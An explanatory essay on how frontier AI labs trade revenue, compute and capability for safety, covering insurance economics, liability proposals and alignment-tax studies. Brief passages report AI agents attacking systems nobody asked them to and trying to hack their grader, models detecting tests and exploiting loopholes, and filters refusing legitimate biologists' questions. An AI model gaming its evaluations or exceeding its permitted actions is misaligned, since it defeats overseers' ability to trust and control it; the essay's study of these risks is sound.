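# How AI Labs Decide What to Give Up for Safety

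## The choice a frontier AI lab faces

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Suppose such a lab has just finished a new model. It could start selling the model today, or hold it for six weeks while staff improve the safeguards, which are any measures in training, use or the lab's own security that reduce the chance or size of harm from the model. If it waits, the lab would lose sales, and a rival may release something better in the meantime. In return, the lab would lower the chance of a disaster that might never have happened anyway. Labs make such choices throughout a model's development, and people inside and outside the companies disagree about how much a lab should give up, who should decide, and how a lab can show that it decided well.

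Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $7.8 billion every six weeks, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Holding back a new model for six weeks would forfeit only part of that, because customers would keep paying for older models. The loss depends on how quickly customers move to new models, and at Anthropic they seem to move fast. Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis reads the company's prospectus as showing that about 80 percent of third-quarter revenue came from models released after April, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. A short hold would lose less than that share, since many of those customers would presumably have stayed with an older Claude for another six weeks, though others might have gone to a competitor.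 In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

### How a lab makes a model, and where it can spend on safety

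Few companies are in this position, largely because of the expense. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The research group Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Computing power is only a rough proxy for capability, but the count shows roughly how small the group is.

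Staff begin by gathering and cleaning an enormous body of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Even at this stage, they can make the model safer by removing material that would teach it dangerous skills. This takes labour and may also remove useful knowledge.

The next step is pretraining. The lab feeds the data through a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for most uses. Since anyone who copies the weights has the model, a lab may delay the run until its security is in order. It can also train a smaller model than its chips would allow.

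In post-training, the lab turns the base model into something people can use. It trains the model further on chosen examples, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. These methods improve the model's mathematics and code, and teach it to refuse requests for help making a nerve agent. Much of the work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, happens at this stage.

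Between rounds of post-training, the lab tests what the model can do and how it behaves. It can spend weeks of staff time on these tests, pay outside testers, and act on the results. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence than it once was, and a lab has to work harder to learn the same amount.

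To turn a finished model into a product, engineers connect it to a chat interface, the web and other software. At this stage they can also add filters that scan requests and answers and block harmful ones. Each filter uses computing power for as long as the product runs.

Labs also use their models internally, often before releasing them to the public. Staff have a model write code and run experiments, including some for developing its successor. Internal use is easy to overlook because the lab has not released anything, but a model can misbehave inside the company's own network. A lab can restrict which systems the model can access, monitor what it does there, and wait a set time before letting a new model help build the next one.

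At release, the lab decides what access to give and to whom. It can sell access over the internet and keep the weights to itself, which lets it continue to spend on safety afterwards by watching for abuse, closing accounts, retraining the model, or withdrawing it if necessary. Or it can publish the weights, after which anyone can run and alter the model and the lab cannot take it back. By the time a lab is choosing between selling a model and holding it, many of its decisions are already settled. Holding the model for six weeks may allow enough time to improve a filter or repeat some tests, but probably not to redo pretraining.

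### Three uses for the same chips

The scarce input at nearly every stage is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The economist Li Gan describes three competing uses for it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The first is inference, which means running models to answer customers' questions and do their work. The second is capability research, which means training stronger models and looking for better ways to train them. The third is safety research, which includes alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When a lab uses more of its compute for safety research, it has less to sell to customers or to use to get ahead of other labs.

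Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Spending has since grown, reaching nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

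It is much harder to find out how much of the research goes to safety. Besides training the models that customers see, labs use their research budgets to run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The rest includes safety research. Epoch AI, which made the underlying estimate, had to combine training and research into one figure, separate from about $2 billion for inference, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes training from research. Gan assumes a scenario in which half of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to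 customers. Anthropic's filing suggests a share well below 45 percent for its own customers.

Another difficulty is that the uses overlap. When a lab's model writes code for the lab's next experiment, the chips do the same work they would do for a paying customer, but the purpose is research. Work that makes a model more reliable at following instructions arguably makes it safer and certainly makes it easier to sell. A lab could report a larger share of compute for safety by relabelling projects. Gan notes that a regulator who set minimum shares would therefore have to observe how the lab classifies its compute.

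### What a lab can give up

Compute is only part of the cost. The sacrifice takes five forms:

- The lab accepts a weaker model, either by building something less capable than it could have or by removing an ability because it is dangerous.
- It spends extra compute on filters, monitoring and safety experiments, at the expense of customers and capability research.
- It refuses legitimate requests, because a filter strict enough to stop a would-be poisoner will also turn away some toxicologists.
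- It delays, starting a training run or releasing a model later than it could.
- It moves staff to safety work, so that researchers who could have been making models more capable do something else.

A lab can, to some extent, trade one of these for another. If a model can give dangerous information about pathogens, the lab might block every question near the subject, which costs the lab little but frustrates biologists. It might run a more precise filter that uses more compute and blocks fewer of the biologists' questions. Or it might delay the model's release until its staff have built such a filter. These options burden different people, and only some of the burdens appear in the company's accounts. The accounts would include the bill for extra chips, but hardly any trace of a biologist who gets no answer and gives up.

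### The harms at issue

The harms that could justify such costs are catastrophic ones. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, misuse for cyberattacks and for bioterrorism appears beside loss of control over AI systems. (Amodei also lists serious economic disruption, which filters and locks would do little to prevent.)

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. The fear is that a model could give a novice the expertise they lack to make biological weapons, or carry out cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses faster than defenders repair them. Refusals, filters and account bans all work by stopping that person from getting the model's help.

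Loss of control requires no such person. The model itself acts against its developers' intentions, and they cannot stop it or cannot undo what it has done. Amodei's example is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. No one was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The relevant safeguards are careful training, interpretability, and limits on what a model can access. A filter on customers' requests would not help much.

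Theft of the weights makes both of these worse. A criminal group or foreign state that steals them can run the model without filters or monitoring and train away its refusals, so the lab's spending on those safeguards protects only its own copy.

### Why the probabilities are judgements

An AI lab cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire, by counting past cases. No AI catastrophe has yet happened on the scale in question, and each new model differs from earlier ones in the respects that matter. A lab can measure parts of the problem, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request in testing, but not how often a missed request leads to an epidemic. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices to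 develop biological weapons, a conclusion that did not put a probability on the risk.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the lab does. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers change the odds through their choices about safeguards, training and holding models back, and so rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If this is right, and it seems hard to deny, any estimate of the risk includes a guess about how much protection a given effort provides. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research provides.

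The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a worked example with a 75 percent probability that humans irreversibly lose control during a period of full-speed AI development. It expects this period to last 18 months and end with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan converts figures like this into a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards over a period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. The 75 percent figure corresponds to an H of about 1.39, or 0.077 a month if spread evenly over the 18 months. Gan instead assumes that the danger rises with capability. The conversion is useful for comparing proposals, but the original probabilities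 are still judgements, not measurements.

Well-informed people disagree widely about how quickly safety research reduces the risks, which no one has measured. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that getting them that low would take many years of slowdown. Neither position conflicts with the 75 percent figure, which assumes no slowdown.

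Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting before the evidence is conclusive may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for it may leave society exposed. They have policymakers in mind, but a lab with a finished model faces much the same dilemma.

### Who decides, and what outsiders can see

If the odds are a matter of judgement, it matters whose judgement counts, and at present it is mostly the lab's. Most of the people who would suffer from an engineered epidemic or a collapse of the internet are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Economists call harm to people who took no part in a decision an externality, and a company that considered only its own profits would ignore most of that harm.

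Some labs have a legal form that is supposed to correct for this. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document offering its shares to the public, describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. On other matters that go to stockholders, a company belonging to the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes. These arrangements settle who may decide, but the duty to balance doesn't determine how many weeks of sales a given reduction in risk is worth. Amodei wants legislation to settle part of the decision by requiring risk assessment and outside testing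 and by limiting the pace of development.

Outsiders currently have little evidence for judging whether these decisions are sound, whoever makes them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. To check this claim, an outsider would need to know what the company would otherwise have done and how much it expected to earn from it. Labs do not usually publish this information, and Denain and Wu observe that they rarely disclose even how they divide their compute. Amodei proposes that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Such a team could at least ask whether a company that delayed a model's release for six weeks was improving its safeguards or waiting for chips.

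## In what sense safety spending is insurance

A six-week delay resembles insurance in that the lab accepts a sure loss now because of a loss that may never come. What the lab gives up, in money, capability or time, corresponds to the premium. But fire insurance pays a homeowner after a fire, whereas a lab that has delayed a model receives nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. This difference affects how much a sensible lab would give up, and whether a lab left to itself would give up enough.

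### Three ways to deal with a possible loss

*Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, traces the field to 1972, when the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished market insurance from self-insurance and self-protection. Market insurance means paying someone else to bear part of a loss. Self-insurance means spending to make a loss smaller if it happens, such as by fitting seat belts in a car. Self-protection means spending to make a loss less likely, such as by fitting a stronger lock on a door. Some measures do both. Good brakes, for example, prevent some crashes and make others less severe.

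Most of a lab's safety spending is self-protection, which makes a disaster less likely. It includes removing dangerous material from training data, filtering requests and guarding the weights. A lab can also spend on self-insurance, which limits the damage once something has gone wrong, by keeping the ability to withdraw a model or confining its agents to one part of the network. Neither kind of spending brings in money after a disaster.

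More risk-averse people buy more self-insurance, but they do not necessarily buy more self-protection, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (working paper 1984, journal version 1985). *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) explains why with an example. Someone with 200 faces a 65 percent chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce the chance to 35 percent. Without protection, this person ends up with either 200 or 100. With it, the outcomes are 170 or 70. The average is 135 and the variance is the same in both cases, but the worst outcome is worse with protection, because an unlucky buyer pays for it and still suffers the loss. Self-protection lowers both outcomes by the same amount, whereas market insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one.

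Some risk-averse people would therefore refuse the offer. Greater risk aversion does increase self-protection when the loss is unlikely enough, which in the simplest version of the model means a probability below one half. The chance that any single release leads to catastrophe is presumably well below that, so a more risk-averse lab would normally spend more. But the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of losing control is above one half, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it. Even there, the puzzle may not extend to the very worst outcomes, because it depends on the buyer surviving the loss and missing the money.

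### The cost-loss rule

Leaving attitudes to risk aside, the basic rule takes one line to derive. Let L be the loss, p₀ its probability without a safeguard, p₁ its probability with the safeguard, and C the safeguard's cost. The expected cost of doing nothing is p₀L, and the expected cost of acting is C + p₁L. The safeguard is worth buying when the second is smaller, which means

C < (p₀ − p₁)L.

A buyer who can choose any amount of protection should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. A safeguard's value depends on how far it lowers the probability of the loss, not on where that probability starts, so cutting a risk from 50 percent to 49 is worth as much as cutting it from 2 percent to 1. People who disagree widely about the overall danger could still agree on what a particular safeguard is worth, if they agreed on how far it lowers the risk.

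The answer also depends on whose loss goes into L. Suppose a workshop worth $1 million stands in a town worth $100 million, and over the workshop's life there is a 2 percent chance of a fire that destroys both. A $20,000 sprinkler would cut that chance to 1 percent. (Sprinklers usually count as self-insurance because they keep a fire small, but this one counts as self-protection because it makes the loss of the whole town less likely.) The owner's expected loss would fall by 1 percent of $1 million, or $10,000, which is half the sprinkler's price, so the owner doesn't buy it. The expected loss of the owner and the town together would fall by 1 percent of $101 million, or $1.01 million, which is $990,000 more than the sprinkler's price.

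The owner has calculated correctly and need not be unusually selfish. The townspeople would benefit from buying the sprinkler themselves if they could agree on how to split the bill and trust the owner to maintain it.

### When a lab's loss stops at its own value

A lab's shareholders are in much the same position, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Imagine a lab worth $500 billion and a catastrophe that would destroy the lab and cost everyone else $10 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $500 million to the shareholders and $10.5 billion to everyone together. If the safeguard costs $2 billion, a lab that considers only its shareholders will not buy it. How much society ought to spend is a harder question, but the two valuations would still differ if the exact numbers changed.

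The gap is smaller for lesser disasters. Amodei's botnet might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a sufficiently valuable lab could pay for if a court ordered it to. An epidemic would also threaten the people who run labs and their families, and some of them care about strangers. The calculation describes a company guided by its share price, and outsiders can't easily measure how far real companies depart from that.

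Liability law is the usual remedy when a business endangers its neighbours. In the workshop case it achieves nothing if the owner has no other property, because the fire destroys the only thing a court could seize. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". An owner with another $5 million in the bank stands to lose $6 million, so the sprinkler is worth $60,000 to the owner, who buys it. But the same owner would refuse to pay a further $100,000 to cut the risk from 1 percent to half a percent, because that reduction is worth $30,000 to the owner, even though it is worth over $500,000 to everyone combined.

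A company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has some financial reason to prevent it, but much less reason to prepare to contain it. The owner with nothing but the workshop still gains $10,000 from the sprinkler, though the sprinkler costs more than that. A firebreak that saved half the town would be worth nothing to this owner, because a $50 million claim would ruin them as surely as a $100 million one. The newsletter writer aashishreddy argues that once a firm's liability exceeds what it can pay, further spending on safety no longer reduces its expected cost. This is right for self-insurance, such as the firebreak, but too strong for self-protection, such as the sprinkler.

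A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the company at fault could pay. That company's incentives would stay the same, because it loses everything either way, but the other companies would have a reason to monitor it. The version of the proposal on Lawfare lists this monitoring as one of its benefits. The monitoring would have to be quite intrusive to work, because labs disclose so little about what they do.

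Compulsory insurance is more direct, because the company pays before the disaster, while it still has money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on the rules for nuclear power. It proposes making AI developers liable for catastrophic events up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and requiring them to insure against that liability. If the workshop owner had to insure the whole town, a fair price would be $2 million without the sprinkler and $1 million with it, so the owner would install it. Even then, the policy would cost as much as the workshop is worth, so the owner might close the workshop. That could well be the right outcome, and accurate pricing might have the same effect on some AI models.

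All of this works only if the price of cover depends on what the buyer does. As Courbage and colleagues explain, insurance can encourage self-protection if protection lowers the price, but otherwise discourages it, because an insured owner has less to lose. An insurer that could not tell whether the sprinkler worked would have to charge every workshop the same. AI insurers can't yet do much better. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points to missing data on the frequency and size of losses, and calls for a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks while start-ups offer dedicated cover, according to Trout, who works for one of the start-ups.

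For the largest risks, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that government act as the insurer and charge developers a fee based on risk estimates from a survey of experts. Nobody would collect after an extinction, but the fee would affect what labs did beforehand. Trout recommends charging for each training run, with a fee that depends on the computing power used. If the fee depended only on computing power, it would reward a lab for training a smaller model, but not for filtering the model better. Of these remedies, a well-priced fee comes closest to making a lab act as if it would bear all the losses itself, but setting that fee requires putting a price on a risk that nobody has measured.

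### Keeping an option open

The discussion so far assumes that a lab decides once, at fixed odds. Often it could instead wait and learn more about the risk before deciding. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped to establish that waiting before an irreversible step can have value, even for someone indifferent to risk.

Courbage and colleagues give a small example. A project earns 1 now, and later either earns 3 or loses 3, with equal chances. Nobody can stop it after it starts. Starting now has an expected value of 1. Waiting gives up the immediate 1, but lets the decision-maker learn which case is true and start only in the good one, so it is worth half of 3, or 1.5. Waiting is better only if it is likely enough to reveal the answer. With a two-in-three chance, it would be worth 1, the same as starting immediately. A lab that holds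 a model for six weeks without running new tests gains little of this value.

The argument therefore applies much more strongly to publishing a model's weights than to selling access to it, though withdrawing a model cannot undo harm already done.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the reasoning to a whole economy that can adopt a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated chance of one. Under the cost-loss rule, applied continuously, a sector should adopt when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster striking now and leaving the sector stuck. In an illustration with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster,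 damage of one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. When the potential damage is large, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it increases the potential damage relative to the output lost in a short delay. Private firms that bear only part of the damage apply the same rule to a smaller loss, and so adopt too early.

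The model assumes that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover harms only by using AI. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. Using it fully in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but shows users whether it is harmful. They can then keep it only if it is harmless, which adds 0.7 on average in the second period. The trial is worth making because it gains 0.5 on average overall. If users cannot withdraw the system after the first period, they lose 0.4 on average over the two periods and should not adopt it.

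Gans's argument is convincing for harms that appear first in small doses. People learned something about swarms of agents from the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, with little harm done. The argument is much less convincing for an engineered epidemic, where the first clear sign may be the catastrophe itself. Together, the two models support a limited release that a lab can reverse and monitor closely for problems, rather than publishing the weights or keeping its AI locked away.

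*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies harms that build up with use, as carbon dioxide does in the atmosphere. Expecting to know more later can justify less caution now, because a better-informed society will handle the problem more efficiently. It can also justify more caution, because society may learn that the danger is severe after it has accumulated a large exposure. In the paper's model, leaving aside any irreversibility, the second effect is stronger only if "prudence", a measure of how strongly people save against future risk, is more than twice their risk aversion. For a standard family of preferences, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, and estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100. The prospect of better safety research therefore does not by itself settle whether a lab should hold back today.

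### When delay is irreversible too

Supporters of moving quickly can use the same argument, because a lab that waits may permanently lose customers, researchers and its lead. The general point is well established. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on pollution control, where a society cannot instantly undo its investment in expensive equipment if the pollution turns out to be harmless. In that setting, the prospect of learning more can favour less prevention now.

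In the earlier example, suppose that rivals move in while the lab waits, reducing its later gain from 3 to some smaller amount. Waiting is then worth half of that amount, so it beats starting now only if the amount is above 2. A lab that expected delay to reduce its later gain by more than a third would be right, judging only by its own interests, to start now. But society does not bear all of the lab's loss. If customers move to a rival with an equally good and equally safe model, they are no worse off, and the rival receives the revenue the lab has lost.

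When a lab gives up its lead for safety, society loses something if the rival is more reckless or if the lead itself was useful for safety. A lab with a six-month lead can slow down later without falling behind, when its models are more dangerous and it knows better what to test for. Giving up the lead now removes that option, which seems to be the best reason for a safety-minded lab to hurry. The strength of that reason depends on rivalry between labs and on whether the lab would actually stop later. If it would keep racing, its lead gives society no extra chance to pause.

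## Alignment tax: capability lost when a model is trained to be safe

Training a model to be safe may make it less capable. For example, training that stops it from helping a poisoner might also make it worse at algebra. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or safety tax, though the term broadly covers any capability, money or time a lab loses by making a model safe, compared with building the same model without that effort. The lost capability is one of the few things given up for safety that people outside the labs can measure, at least on models they can download and train.

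### What counts as a tax

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase "alignment tax" in an August 2019 talk, the earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for the term, and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The published talk, *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), discusses ways to reduce the tax. According to the EA Forum's summary of Christiano's view, the alternative is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) then measured the tax on language models of several sizes.

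In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the cost of alignment into three types. A performance tax is the ability a model loses, a development tax is the staff time, computing power and payment for human feedback that alignment takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay in releasing the model. Leike guessed that aligning OpenAI's InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The work took about nine months the first time, and later about three.

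Leike also suggested converting a performance tax, such as a loss of benchmark points, into the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model must generate two answers and keep the better one to match the original model's score, it needs twice the computing power, a tax of 100 percent. Extra computing power may not restore every lost skill, though.

Some of the capability a model loses during safety training may have nothing to do with safety, because any further training can damage what a neural network learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. To measure the loss caused by safety itself, they would have to compare the model with a copy given the same amount of training on unrelated material. Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *The Poison of Alignment*. They tuned a model to follow instructions with and without safety-minded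 answers in the data, and the version trained with them did 4 to 33 percent worse on reasoning tests.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a quicker way to tell alignment tax from forgetting. If careful prompting or a few worked examples bring a skill back, training has suppressed it, and the guide calls this alignment tax. If the original model succeeds and the tuned one fails completely, the guide calls this forgetting. Some researchers, however, treat the whole tax as a kind of forgetting.

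A model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent because its developers chose that behaviour, not because it has lost any knowledge of chemistry. Wrongly refusing harmless requests makes a model less useful, but the lab can change this without teaching the model any chemistry. These refusals can still distort measurements of capability, since most benchmarks score a refusal as a wrong answer.

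### Comparing a model with its twin

The basic experiment takes one model, gives a copy safety training, and puts both through the same tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests and θ stands for the model's weights before and after safety training. A positive Δ is a loss. Researchers need a safety score as well, because a method that costs nothing may also achieve nothing. By repeating the experiment with stronger and weaker training, they can plot capability against safety as a trade-off curve. The best attainable curve is the Pareto frontier, along which any gain in one means a loss in the other.

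In the InstructGPT experiment, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The team trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to score well with it, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The largest version, with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), lost ground on several standard tests. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in recovered most of the loss:

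| Test, with worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| Reading with reasoning (DROP) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Without them, the DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and the mixing brought it back only to 15.23. The final training run for the mixed version took an extra 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2 percent of the 3,640 that went into GPT-3.

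InstructGPT is the classic example of an alignment tax, but we can learn little from it about how much capability must be given up to prevent catastrophes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) points out that InstructGPT's training did not include harmlessness; the model lost capability from being taught to do what people asked.

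In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, for both harmlessness and helpfulness. They first tuned it to follow instructions and measured only what changed after that. As its alignment score rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. Stopping early or penalising large changes to the weights reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the alignment score. A simpler method, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, gave the best trade-off curve between capability and alignment.

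The team then varied the blend from layer to layer and tested this on Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had already released. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10 to 9.32 percent, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93, and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The released model was therefore not on the frontier, and part of the capability it had lost in training had brought no gain in alignment.

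### A geometric account

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a shape for these curves. While a model processes text, its internal state at any layer is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction v, so that moving the state along v makes the model safer. A capability has a direction c, along which its score rises fastest. Both vectors have length 1.

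Safety training shifts the state by δ. Because developers usually penalise training that takes a model far from its starting point, the shift has a maximum length B. The gain in safety is the part of the shift along v, and the change in capability is the part along c:

ΔS = v·δ and ΔC = c·δ.

If α is the angle between v and c, the greatest safety gain available for a given change in capability is

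ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Suppose the angle is 120 degrees, so that safety and capability partly conflict. Training straight along v gains B of safety and loses 0.5B of capability. A lab could gain 0.87B of safety without losing any capability, or 0.96B by accepting a loss of 0.25B. Gaining the last 0.04B of safety would double that loss. At 90 degrees, the lab could gain the full B of safety without losing any capability.

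For several capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space spanned by the capability directions. With a single capability, τ is cos²α, or 0.25 in the example. The safety available without losing capability is B√(1 − τ).

Squaring removes the sign, which determines whether training along v raises or lowers capability. At 60 degrees τ is also 0.25, but training along v raises capability by 0.5B. Under the paper's equations, safety and capability rise together at small angles and conflict most near 180 degrees, but Young describes angles near zero as the hardest case, where safety gains reduce capability almost one for one. It seems better to read τ as a measure of entanglement, which can produce either a tax or a bonus.

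Young also predicts that part of the tax will shrink as models grow. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap by accident. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, they add m/d to the tax rate on average. A hundred of them would add 0.1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions but only 0.01 in a space of 10,000. Other overlaps come from the subject itself and remain at any model size, because some of the chemistry that helps a student also helps a poisoner. Young expects the overlap to be accidental for arithmetic and translation, and inherent in the subject for chemistry and persuasive writing.

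The paper reports no experiments to test these predictions. The theory holds only for small changes and typical inputs, so it does not cover inputs from people trying to defeat the safeguards. It also assumes that v represents the right idea of safety, and getting that right may be the harder problem.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can disrupt it. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested this on s1.1-32B, an ordinary model that other researchers had trained to reason. They gave it five passes over 1,000 safety examples from either DirectRefusal, where a short, fixed thought precedes each refusal, or SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning about each request. They then measured accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and used an automated judge to count harmful answers to 1,000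 harmful prompts.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason. The most likely explanation is that a thousand short, identical thoughts taught it to stop reasoning at length. If so, much of the loss came from the format of the examples, and training on short answers to harmless questions might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

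SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but almost a third of the answers were still harmful. It lost about 0.24 points of accuracy for each point of harmful answers removed, compared with 0.52 for DirectRefusal. The tradeoff was worse on another reasoning model, LIMO32B, where SafeChain lowered the science test score by 8 points and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. On a DeepSeek model, the loss was 1 point, and harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The researchers suspect the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model.

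Both kinds of training took 15 minutes or less on eight chips, so a trivial development tax can accompany a severe performance tax.

The loss also varies by subject. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), strengthening alignment in Qwen2.5-7B cut its score on school mathematics problems from 82.22 to 65.50. Its general knowledge score fell only from 71.39 to 69.31, and its truthfulness improved. The same change lowered a Llama model's mathematics score by about 2 points. An average over many tests could hide a loss that matters a great deal to some customers.

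### Making the tax smaller

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides attempts to reduce the tax into those that write better safety examples and those that change how the model learns from them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) takes the first approach and is consistent with the suspicion about SafeChain. The researchers steer a model towards refusing harmful requests, have it write out its own safety reasoning, and train it on the result. They report favourable trade-offs between safety and capability on the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families.

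The second approach has produced the largest test. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step they calculate which change to the weights would improve safety, g_s, and which would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their product g_s·g_r is negative, they remove the conflicting part:

g_s′ = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r.

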